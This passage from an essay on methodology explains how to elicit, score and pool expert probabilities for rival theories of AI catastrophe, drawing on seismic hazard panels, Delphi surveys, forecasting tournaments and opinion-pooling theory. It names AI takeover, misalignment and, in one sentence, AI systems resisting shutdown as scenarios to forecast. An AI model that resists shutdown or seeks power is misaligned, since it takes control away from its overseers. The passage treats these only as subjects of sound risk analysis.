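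### Advocates and evaluators

IDEA gives every panelist the same job. This is awkward when the panel is judging rival theories, because the people who know a theory best are often the ones who proposed it, and they may not judge its competitors fairly. Earthquake scientists have a procedure that separates arguing for a model from weighing it.

In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each ran a large study of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. The two studies reached very different results for many of the same sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, reported in 1997 that much of the disagreement came from how the studies had handled their experts rather than from the science.

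In the committee's recommended procedure, a "proponent" argues for one model as strongly as the evidence allows. An evaluator has to consider all the models, question their proponents and then judge how much weight each model deserves in the logic tree. One person may take both roles at different times, but must make clear which role they are in. The committee wanted the final weights to represent the range of views that well-informed specialists would hold, so evaluators do more than report their own opinions. A separate panel reviews the process while it is under way.

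For AI, an organiser could ask Carlsmith to argue for the theory that power-seeking AI would cause the catastrophe, Kulveit for gradual disempowerment, and a specialist in nuclear strategy for AI-driven war. The evaluators would hear and question all three before dividing 100% probability among the theories. Nobody seems to have tried this.

Evaluators would be hard to find. Many people who know the literature well already favour a theory, and outsiders would depend so heavily on the presentations that a good speaker might win them over. The catch-all would have no advocate, so evaluators would probably give it too low a probability. The organiser could assign someone to argue that the true theory is not on the list, perhaps by describing theories that earlier lists missed.

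### The MIT study of 24 risks

The MIT study of 272 experts used a more traditional form of the Delphi method, with no meeting. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds of online questionnaires, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers and other people's anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. The later questionnaires came with each person's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

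The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them (79%) finished all three rounds. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

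A catastrophe in this study meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
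| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | – | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of these risks means little. The order also depends on who answered, because participants rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, and the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. Comparing misalignment with inequality therefore partly means comparing two groups of people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

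Each risk had its own 100 points, so the 24 probabilities of catastrophe need not total 100%. The risks also overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping somebody make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". They didn't ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and it can't be calculated from these figures. It could be as low as 21.5% if the other catastrophes happened only alongside one from dangerous capabilities, or far higher if they tended to happen separately. A question about theories would have needed one set of 100 points for all the possible causes.

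The threshold for catastrophe is much lower than in studies of existential catastrophe, so the figures look alarming next to other forecasts. The organisers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The experts put the probability of catastrophe from false or misleading information at 12.8% under business as usual, which is easier to understand as a forecast of very large losses than of the end of civilisation.

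Partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly over the options listed, may also have affected the answers. An equal split over five levels of harm would put 20% on "catastrophic". In the simple model of this tendency, an expert who saw no chance of catastrophe would still answer 5% if the equal split had a weight of 25%. The probability of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, even with pragmatic mitigations. Some of that may be real concern, and a few very high answers can raise an average. The study did not include a comparison that would separate concern from the effect of the scale.

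### How wording moves answers

The MIT study also asked its experts to name the three risks that worried them most over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts) and power centralisation (23.5%) were named most often, much as in the severity ratings. But competitive dynamics, rated among the most severe risks, was not in the top five, and overreliance on AI came eighth, though it ranked twentieth for severity. Unlike the severity ratings, this question went to all the experts, so these differences may partly reflect who answered as well as what was asked.

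Random assignment removes that problem. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a randomized experiment alongside its tournament on existential risk, asking college graduates from the general public for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 2%, or 1 in 50, among those who answered in percentages. Among those who answered in odds of the form "1 in X", it was about 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller.

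The odds version also gave examples of rare events, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But a percentage scale does make very small numbers hard to express. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is unlikely may write 1% because it feels like the bottom of the scale, while an example such as death by lightning shows that probabilities can be much lower. The experiment suggests that many people have no stable opinion about such small probabilities and form one partly from the question, though it doesn't prove that the lower answer is correct. Experts have thought about the subject for longer, and the question may influence them less, but that needs testing too.

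Wording can also make a narrower event look more likely than a broader one that includes it. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked one group of AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. They asked another group how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI systems was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second question describes only one route to the catastrophe in the first, so its probability should not be higher. Mentioning the cause may have brought a particular scenario to mind, as support theory would predict. Similarly, an organiser who describes one theory vividly and another in a few dry words may lead experts to give the first a higher probability.

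Whether experts answer in odds or percentages should matter less for conditional probabilities, because these are rarely tiny. An organiser could still test this by asking half the panel to divide 100% among the theories and the other half to compare them, for example by saying how many times more likely takeover is than war. Comparisons also show whether each expert's answers are consistent. Someone who finds takeover four times as likely as war, and war twice as likely as misuse, should find takeover eight times as likely as misuse. If the expert says three times, at least one of the answers needs more thought.

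### Why a score needs an outcome

Consistent answers can still be wrong. The usual way to reward accuracy is a scoring rule, which gives a forecast points based on the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe.

Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose an expert gives takeover 60%, war 30% and "other" 10%, and earns points equal to the probability she gave to the correct theory. If she reports honestly, she expects 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 points. If she claims to be certain of takeover, she expects 0.6 points, so the rule rewards her for exaggerating.

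The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, avoids this. For a list of theories it is:

S = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the reported probability of theory i, and oᵢ is 1 if that theory turns out to be correct and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the expert's real beliefs are qᵢ, the score she expects is:

E(S) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² + Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

Her report affects only the first sum, which is zero when she reports what she believes. In the example, her expected score is 0.54 if she reports honestly and a worse 0.80 if she claims to be certain of takeover.

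But nobody can calculate the score without knowing the outcome. If AI causes no catastrophe, nobody will find out which theory would have explained one. If AI does cause one, there may be no survivors to score the experts, and any survivors might disagree about a mixed case, such as a war that an AI system provoked. An organiser therefore needs something else to score.

### Testing experts on questions with known answers

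Roger Cooke developed his classical method in the 1980s and 1990s. It uses seed questions, whose answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn. According to *Had enough of experts?* (2024), the method weights experts by their calibration (how well their stated uncertainty matches the facts) and information (how narrow their answers are).

Experts often give three values for each seed question. They think the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the first, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. The truth should therefore fall between the first and third values in about nine questions out of ten. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored.

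Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. The true answer falls between the first expert's low and middle values on five questions and between the middle and high values on the other five. It falls below the second expert's low value on three questions, above the high value on three, and in each of the two middle ranges on two. The usual formula gives the first expert a calibration score of about 0.55 and the second about 0.002. If their information scores are equal, the first expert receives about 300 times the second's weight, or more than 99% of the total.

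*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) notes that methods of this kind often give weight to only a few experts, and sometimes to only one. It also warns that good seed questions are hard to choose and add to everyone's work. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), three neurologists answered ten seed questions to estimate just five quantities for a clinical trial.

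The choice of seed questions could decide which theory of AI catastrophe is given the highest probability. Experts on machine learning would probably do well on questions about AI progress and may be inclined to favour takeover, while experts on international relations would do better on questions about past crises and may be inclined to favour war. Using only one kind of question would give more weight to one theory's supporters before anybody had considered the theories. A mixture would be fairer, but somebody would still have to choose the proportions.

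Murray and colleagues tried a smaller test that doesn't require known outcomes. They changed three estimates in one of their models, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave the altered version to the expert who reviewed the model, with a warning that some values might be false. For example, they cut the chance that criminals could collect the victim's files from 90% to 25%, and the expert replied that this stage wouldn't be a significant obstacle. In all three cases the expert's comments were closer to the original estimate than to the false one. Because the test involved only three changes and one expert, who had been warned, it shows little more than that this reviewer was paying attention. But an organiser could use the same method to check whether evaluators notice a flawed argument for a theory they like.

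### Predicting other people's answers

Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for questions that events can't settle. The organiser divides forecasters into two groups that don't communicate and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median answer. If forecasters believe that the other group is sensible, well informed and trying to get the answer right, the best way to predict its median is to work out the right answer themselves. In one experiment on questions whose outcomes could be checked, forecasters with this incentive were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcomes directly.

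The method gives people a reason to think carefully about a question that would otherwise carry no reward, but it rewards agreement. If both groups overlook the same theory, everyone scores well for overlooking it. An expert who sees a flaw in the popular argument scores higher by predicting the popular answer than by reporting her own. It would therefore be sensible to ask each expert for both her own probability and her prediction of the other group's, and to score only the prediction.

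A third substitute is to score forecasts of events in the next few years. This works best with events that are more likely under one theory than another. Suppose supporters of the takeover theory give an event a 40% chance of happening by 2030, and supporters of the war theory give it 10%. The result would favour the takeover theory by four to one if the event happens, and the war theory by three to two (90% against 60%) if it doesn't.

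Supporters of each theory have to state their predictions in advance, because almost any theory can be made to fit an event afterwards. Some theories also imply little about the near future. If someone expects gradual disempowerment to take half a century, a few years of stable institutions wouldn't count against their view.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament combined several of these methods. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams, first with people from their own group and later with people from the other, and could revise their answers. The organisers also showed participants some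 earlier estimates, which may have influenced their forecasts. For questions about the distant future, the institute used reciprocal scoring.

As in the institute's later studies, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The median estimates for AI as the cause were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
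|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimates were nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough estimate of how often each group expected such a catastrophe to end in extinction, about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. It is rough because it divides medians and ignores extinctions that take longer than five years. But it suggests that the groups disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether humanity would survive one.

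Months of discussion brought the two groups hardly any closer to agreement, and some of the same researchers later organised an adversarial collaboration to find out why. The tournament treated AI as a single cause, so its medians don't show which theories the participants had in mind.

### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Those 38 covered biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and progress in AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened.

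AI advanced faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
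| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts predicted some green technology less accurately than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Over all the questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of tournament participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

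Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about slow trends, or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits such rules. Someone who always predicted no change would have scored well on these 38 questions without knowing anything about AI, but would give every AI catastrophe a probability of zero, because theories of AI catastrophe describe breaks with the past.

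### From short-term accuracy to theories

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The participants' accuracy therefore gives no reason to favour the higher or the lower estimates.

These results also don't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-term questions. With 169 people, a correlation would normally have to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a strong relationship in this group would have shown up, but a weak one might not have. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. The four AI results in the table are not really separate tests, because anyone who underestimated general progress in AI would probably have got all of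 them wrong.

The experts' better forecasts on AI bear mainly on how soon very capable systems will arrive. They are a reason to expect such systems earlier, but they hardly help anyone choose between theories of takeover, war and misuse, because several theories share the same claims about timing. The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises in 2023 mostly doubted the later ones, about enormous damage and a failure to recover, and none of the AI results in the table tested those.

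More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including some on computer research spending, employment and the use of nuclear weapons. They will give a better measure of forecasting skill over eight years, but the organisers did not choose them to distinguish theories of AI catastrophe. A panel that wanted to test the theories against each other would have to write its own questions, with supporters of each theory naming events that they expect and their rivals don't. For example, panellists could forecast whether AI systems will be caught resisting shutdown outside a test, whether a military crisis will escalate because of an automated decision, or how much of government revenue will come from taxes on labour.

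## Combining the answers

An elicitation gives the organiser one set of probabilities from each expert. The organiser usually wants to combine these into one set for the whole panel, which statisticians call pooling. The choice of pooling method can change the result as much as replacing half the panel would.

### Medians that don't add up

Organisers often report the median answer for each theory, because one extreme answer hardly moves a median. But these medians can total much less than 100%, as they did in the 2020 survey, or much more. Suppose three experts each give 80% to a different theory and 10% to each of the other two. Every median is then 10%, and the total is 30%. If each expert instead gives 0% to a different theory and 50% to each of the other two, every median is 50% and the total is 150%.

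Rescaling the 2020 medians to total 100% would still leave them unreliable for groups of theories. The medians for the three scenarios about misaligned AI add up to between 30% and 37.5%, which rescaling would raise to between 40% and 48%. Yet the median respondent gave those three scenarios a combined 50%. Blank answers may explain part of the gap, but the sum of several medians can differ from the median of the summed answers even without blanks. An organiser who wants a figure for a group of theories should add up each expert's answers and then take the median of those totals.

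### Two kinds of average

The linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities for each theory:

P(Tⱼ) = w₁ × p₁(Tⱼ) + w₂ × p₂(Tⱼ) + … + wₘ × pₘ(Tⱼ)

Here pᵢ(Tⱼ) is expert i's probability for theory j, and the weights w total 1. They can be equal, or they can reflect past performance, as in Cooke's method. The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities, with the weights as exponents:

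P(Tⱼ) = p₁(Tⱼ)^w₁ × p₂(Tⱼ)^w₂ × … × pₘ(Tⱼ)^wₘ / Z

Z is the sum of these products over all the theories, and dividing each product by Z makes the results total 100%. With two equally weighted experts, the product for a theory is √(p₁p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the experts gave that theory.

| | Takeover | War | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Expert B | 10% | 10% | 80% |
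| Linear pool | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Logarithmic pool, before dividing by Z | 28.3% | 10% | 28.3% |
| Logarithmic pool | 42.5% | 15% | 42.5% |

Both experts gave war 10%, but the logarithmic pool gives it 15% because the pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' probability ratios. Expert A thinks takeover is eight times as likely as war and expert B thinks they are equally likely, so the pool makes takeover √8, or about 2.8, times as likely as war.

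Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that when there are more than two possibilities, linear pools are the only rules that both base the pooled probability of an event solely on the experts' probabilities for that event and preserve the experts' opinions when they all agree. An organiser who uses a linear pool therefore can't change the result for war by adding or removing other theories, provided that the experts' own probabilities for war stay the same. Those probabilities will probably change, however, because of partition dependence.

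The logarithmic pool's result depends on how the options are listed, even if the experts' own probabilities do not. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out in *Geometric Pooling*, another name for the same method, that it is defined only for a particular partition. If war and misuse become a single option in the example, expert A gives takeover 80% and the merged option 20%, expert B gives them 10% and 90%, and the pooled figure for takeover falls from 42.5% to 40%. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes the property that the logarithmic pool lacks here, which is that an event's probability should be the same whether one pools the detailed opinions and then adds them up, or adds up each person's opinions and then pools the totals.

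Some organisers may want to give a specialist in war more weight on war and a specialist in machine learning more weight on takeover. Dietrich and List show that this doesn't work in a linear pool, because the results may no longer total 100%. Each expert therefore needs a single weight for all the theories. Suppose the war specialist gives war 60% and takeover 40%, while the machine-learning specialist gives war 20% and takeover 80%. If each has 80% of the weight on their own subject, the pooled figures are 52% for war and 72% for takeover, a total of 124%.

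### Zeros and very small answers

If any expert gives a theory 0%, the logarithmic pool also gives it 0%, however many others think it likely. If every theory has at least one expert who rules it out, the pool gives no answer, because zeros can't be rescaled to total 100%. A linear pool, by contrast, keeps every value that any expert considers plausible, as Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) put it in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*.

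Very small answers have a milder form of the same effect. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one expert who says 0.1% and another who says 50%. The logarithmic pool of these answers is about 3%, and the linear pool is 25%.

The logarithmic pool gives heavy weight to an expert's near-zero probability, which is sometimes desirable. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and seen nothing, so she gives it 0.04% and divides the rest equally between the other two. Another has done the same with the second bed. Together, their observations almost prove that the monster is under the third bed. The logarithmic pool gives that bed 94.6%, but the linear pool gives it only 49.98%, the same as each expert did.

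The veto is reasonable in this case because each expert has looked. An expert who gives 0.04% to gradual disempowerment has no comparable observation to rely on, and may simply find the idea silly. People also state very small probabilities unreliably, as the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of percentages and odds showed. Suppose nine experts give a theory 20%, and the tenth would give it 2% if asked for a percentage but 1 in 30 million if asked for odds. A logarithmic pool over two options, the theory and everything else, gives the theory 16% with the tenth expert's percentage and 5% with the odds. A linear pool gives about 18% with either answer.

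An organiser who prefers the logarithmic pool could set a minimum answer, such as 1%, and check how much the result changes with a different minimum. If it changes a lot, the pooled figure depends more on the organiser's choice than on the experts' answers.

### Evidence for each rule

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that the logarithmic pool has typically been more accurate than the linear pool on real forecasts, citing a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues. It also notes that plain averages often beat more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit the quirks of past data.

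Such comparisons need questions with known outcomes, and it isn't clear that the results carry over to theories of AI catastrophe. A commenter on *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* suggests that the logarithmic pool may do well because better-informed forecasters give more extreme probabilities, and the pool gives those more influence. Nobody has shown that the experts who are most certain about the causes of an AI catastrophe know the most about them.

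If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the linear pool, which is the ordinary average of their probabilities, gives 5.5%. Averaging the logarithms of their odds gives about 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* calls 3.2% a bad answer and recommends 5.5%, which is the correct probability if you think each expert is equally likely to be right. Critics of Froolow's essay used the same reasoning to defend the ordinary average over possible worlds.

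Experts may each hold part of the evidence, in which case it is a mistake to treat one as right and the other as wrong. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, two people start with no idea how biased a coin is. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the coin is probably close to fair. A linear pool of their opinions has two peaks, one near 70% heads and one near 30%, and gives little probability to a fair coin. The logarithmic pool has one peak, at 50%, but it is too wide, as if they had seen only 100 tosses in total.

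The two rules sometimes agree. In the same example, the logarithmic pool over the possible biases gives a 50% chance that the next toss will land heads, and so does a plain average of the two people's predictions for that toss. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that this agreement holds for a family of starting opinions when both people have seen equally many tosses.

Dietrich and List think the choice depends on what the pooled figures are for. In their view, the linear pool can be defended as a fair representation of a group's opinions, but not as the best estimate of the truth. For that estimate, they favour the logarithmic pool when people's opinions rest on shared information, and multiplication without averaging when each person has private information. By these standards, a survey that describes the field should use the linear pool. A panel that advises a government on the most likely cause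 of a catastrophe has some reason to use the logarithmic pool, because AI risk experts rely on much the same published arguments. The panel would still need to deal with the very small answers.

### Averaging before or after assuming a catastrophe

The order of the calculations can matter more than the choice of average. Suppose expert A puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% and thinks misalignment would explain it in 90% of cases. Expert B puts the chance at 1% and thinks misuse would explain it in 90% of cases. Each gives the remaining 10% to the other's theory.

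If the organiser averages the experts' conditional answers, misalignment gets a probability of (90% + 10%)/2 = 50%. The organiser could instead average the joint probabilities, meaning the probability that a catastrophe happens and has a particular cause, and then calculate the conditional probability from those averages.

| | Catastrophe from misalignment | Catastrophe from misuse | No catastrophe |
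|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99% |
| Linear pool | 22.55% | 2.95% | 74.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2.8% | 2.8% | 94.3% |

In the linear pool, the total probability of catastrophe is 25.5%, and misalignment accounts for 22.55/25.5 = 88% of it. Averaging the joint probabilities weights each expert's conditional answer by their P(doom), so expert A's counts 50 times as much as expert B's.

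Someone who began by trusting both experts equally can use the 88% figure to judge what will have caused a catastrophe if one happens. Expert A thought a catastrophe 50 times as likely as expert B did, so a catastrophe would be strong evidence that A understood the danger better, and it would then be reasonable to trust A's explanation more. The joint average is also the right basis for dividing a safety budget, because the benefit of preventing a type of catastrophe depends on how likely that type is.

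The 50% figure is better for describing what experts think about the causes, because it gives a sceptic's view of the mechanism as much weight as anyone else's. Equal weighting is useful if the experts' P(doom) figures differ for reasons unrelated to the theories, for instance because A counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe and B counts only extinction. A sceptic may also have studied misuse more carefully than anyone who expects doom.

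The 2020 organisers asked for conditional probabilities, so their means gave optimists and pessimists equal influence. In an average of joint probabilities, a respondent who put the overall risk at 100% would count a thousand times as much as one who put it at 0.1%, and the survey had respondents who gave each of these figures. If the most worried respondents favoured different theories from the rest, the joint average could differ greatly from the published figures, but outsiders can't calculate it without the individual answers. Future organisers could ask for both kinds of probability and publish both averages.

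The order makes no difference with the logarithmic pool, which gives misalignment 50% whether the organiser pools the conditional or the joint answers. Assuming that a catastrophe has happened is a kind of update on evidence. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) calls a rule "externally Bayesian" if it gives the same result whether the group pools before or after updating. Genest had already shown, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, that the logarithmic pool is the only such rule under certain technical conditions.

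However, the logarithmic pool can give a lower total probability of catastrophe when the organiser asks about each cause separately, even though neither expert has changed their mind. In the example, the total is 5.7%, but it would have been 9.1% if the organiser had asked only whether a catastrophe would happen and pooled the answers of 50% and 1%. The linear pool gives 25.5% both times, because its probability for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List note that rules with the externally Bayesian property typically lack this independence from the other options, so an organiser has to decide which kind of consistency matters more.

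### When an average describes nobody

No expert in the earlier example would accept the linear pool of 45% for takeover, 10% for war and 45% for misuse, because expert A is fairly sure of takeover and expert B of misuse. A panel in which everybody was torn between takeover and misuse would produce the same averages. That panel would need more evidence, while two confident camps need to find out why the evidence they already have leads them to opposite conclusions.

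Averaging can also make events dependent when every expert considers them independent. Suppose two experts think that two premises are independent. One gives each premise 90%, so the chance that both are true is 81%. The other gives each 10%, so the chance of both is 1%. The average for each premise is 50%, and the average for both together is 41%. In the pooled opinion, learning that one premise is true therefore raises the probability of the other from 50% to 82%. Dietrich and List say that the logarithmic pool has this problem too, but they doubt that a pool should always preserve judgements of independence, since some are accidental.

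An average can still be useful. Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, which every member adopts as their own opinion, from a compromise, which members use only when they act for the group. A foundation that must divide one budget needs a compromise, and an average can provide one even if no expert would have chosen the same figures.

An organiser should report camps separately when there is good evidence that they exist and readers would draw different conclusions from them than from the overall average. It's best to define the camps in advance, for example by profession or by the answer to a question about whether training will produce AI systems with goals of their own. If an organiser looks for clusters only after seeing the answers, some will appear by chance, especially when the experts are as unsure as the 2020 respondents said they were. Those respondents disagreed widely without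 forming separate camps, so a chart of their individual answers would have been more informative than a single average or a division into camps. The organiser should also give the size of each camp, since an average of four people's answers is weak evidence of what others in that camp think.

### Pooling ranges

Some experts prefer to give a range, such as 10% to 40%, instead of one number. For ranges over a partition to be consistent, the lower limits can't total more than 100%, and the upper limits can't total less than 100%. A single limit can also conflict with the others. If an expert gives takeover 40% to 80% but says that war is at least 20% and "other" at least 10%, takeover can't exceed 70%, and the organiser should ask the expert which limit to change.

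No way of combining ranges works well when experts disagree strongly. Suppose one expert gives war a probability of 10% to 20% and another gives it 50% to 60%. Averaging the limits produces 30% to 40%, which is outside both experts' ranges. Taking the lowest and highest limits produces 10% to 60%, which includes both opinions but also the values between them. With this method, a single expert who answers "0% to 100%" would also make the combined range useless. Keeping only the values that both experts accept leaves nothing. In such a case, it is most informative to publish both ranges.

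### Belief and plausibility

A range shows that an expert is unsure, but not how much evidence there is for and against a theory. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a May brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes measuring these separately. In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of only one star. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. A probability estimate might be 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. If you had seen all six sides, the three figures would be the same.

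These measures come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a person leave part of the total uncommitted. Lohn applies them only to whether a catastrophe happens, but they can also describe rival theories. Suppose an expert assumes that a catastrophe has happened, commits 0.4 to misalignment and 0.2 to misuse, and leaves the other 0.4 uncommitted among misalignment, misuse and everything else. The Belief in an explanation is the total committed to it. Its Plausibility is 1 minus the total committed to explanations that exclude it.

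| Explanation | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Misuse | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Any other theory | 0 | 0.4 |
| Misalignment or misuse | 0.6 | 1 |

The third row shows why this could be useful for the catch-all. The expert has no evidence for any unnamed theory but can't rule one out. On an ordinary questionnaire, she would have to give "other" a definite probability, and readers couldn't tell her answer from that of a colleague who had a particular unlisted scenario in mind.

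Lohn also argues that separate questions could show what a disagreement is about. In an earlier study, a sceptical group put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both could have had the same Belief in extinction, 0.05%, if the sceptics committed 49.95% against it and the concerned group only 0.15%, leaving the rest open. They would then disagree only about the evidence against extinction. This is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks the groups' arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

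### Objections to using these measures for decisions

The most practical difficulty is that Belief and Plausibility may not be enough to settle a decision. Suppose two projects cost the same. One would prevent a certain share of the catastrophes caused by misalignment, and the other would prevent 1.5 times that share of the catastrophes caused by misuse. In the example above, the relative value of the misalignment project is between 0.4 and 0.8, and that of the misuse project is between 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 and 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The misalignment project is better in the worst case and the misuse project is better in the best case, and the measures give no basis for choosing which case to compare.

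There are several ways to turn Beliefs back into probabilities. Lohn's formula for catastrophe divides the Belief in it by the sum of the Beliefs for and against. Extending the formula to theories by ignoring the uncommitted part gives misalignment 67%, misuse 33% and "other" nothing, which defeats the purpose of admitting ignorance. Sharing the uncommitted part equally among the three options gives about 53% for misalignment, 33% for misuse and 13% for "other", but the result then depends on how many options are listed, as do the answers of experts who lean towards equal shares.

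Using Belief directly as a probability can also guarantee a loss. Suppose an expert sells three tickets, one for misalignment, one for misuse and one for any other theory, and each pays $100 if its theory is the explanation. An expert who set prices by Belief would charge $40, $20 and $0. A buyer of all three would pay $60 and be certain to collect $100, so the expert would lose $40. A defender can reply that Belief measures evidence and is not meant to set prices, but then decisions need a different number to use as a probability.

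Dempster's rule multiplies the experts' commitments, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. Yager's rule instead treats the contradictory combinations as ignorance. Lohn works through a case in which one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain.

| What the experts mean by the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
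| They don't know | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Both rules assume that the experts provide independent evidence. For experts who have assessed the same evidence, Lohn suggests a version of the logarithmic pool.

Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results when experts disagree strongly, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose one expert commits 0.99 to misalignment and 0.01 to "other", and another commits 0.99 to war and 0.01 to "other". "Other" is the only explanation that neither expert has ruled out, so the rule makes it certain, although both thought it very unlikely. The logarithmic pool would give the same result, because a zero from either expert rules an explanation out.

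Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with strange and varied results is an important shortcoming, and defends the measures more as a way to think and communicate about risk than as a way to make estimates more accurate. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) reports similar limits in other fields. The figures depend heavily on subjective judgement, there is no universal standard for calibrating them, and they are little used where regulators require standard numbers.

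An organiser can let experts leave some probability uncommitted and still get a full set of probabilities to pool. The form could include an "uncommitted" box, separate from "other", and then ask the expert to divide that amount among the theories as if a decision depended on it. The organiser would then also know how much of each probability was a guess.

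## Why experts in a small field do not judge independently

Averaging several people's answers reduces error because one person's mistakes partly cancel another's. Averaging helps much less if the experts are dependent, meaning that their errors tend to go the same way because they share sources or training, or trust the same people. Experts can be dependent without discussing the questionnaire. For example, two people who believed the same faulty argument as students may both repeat the mistake years later.

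### About a thousand people and one large funder

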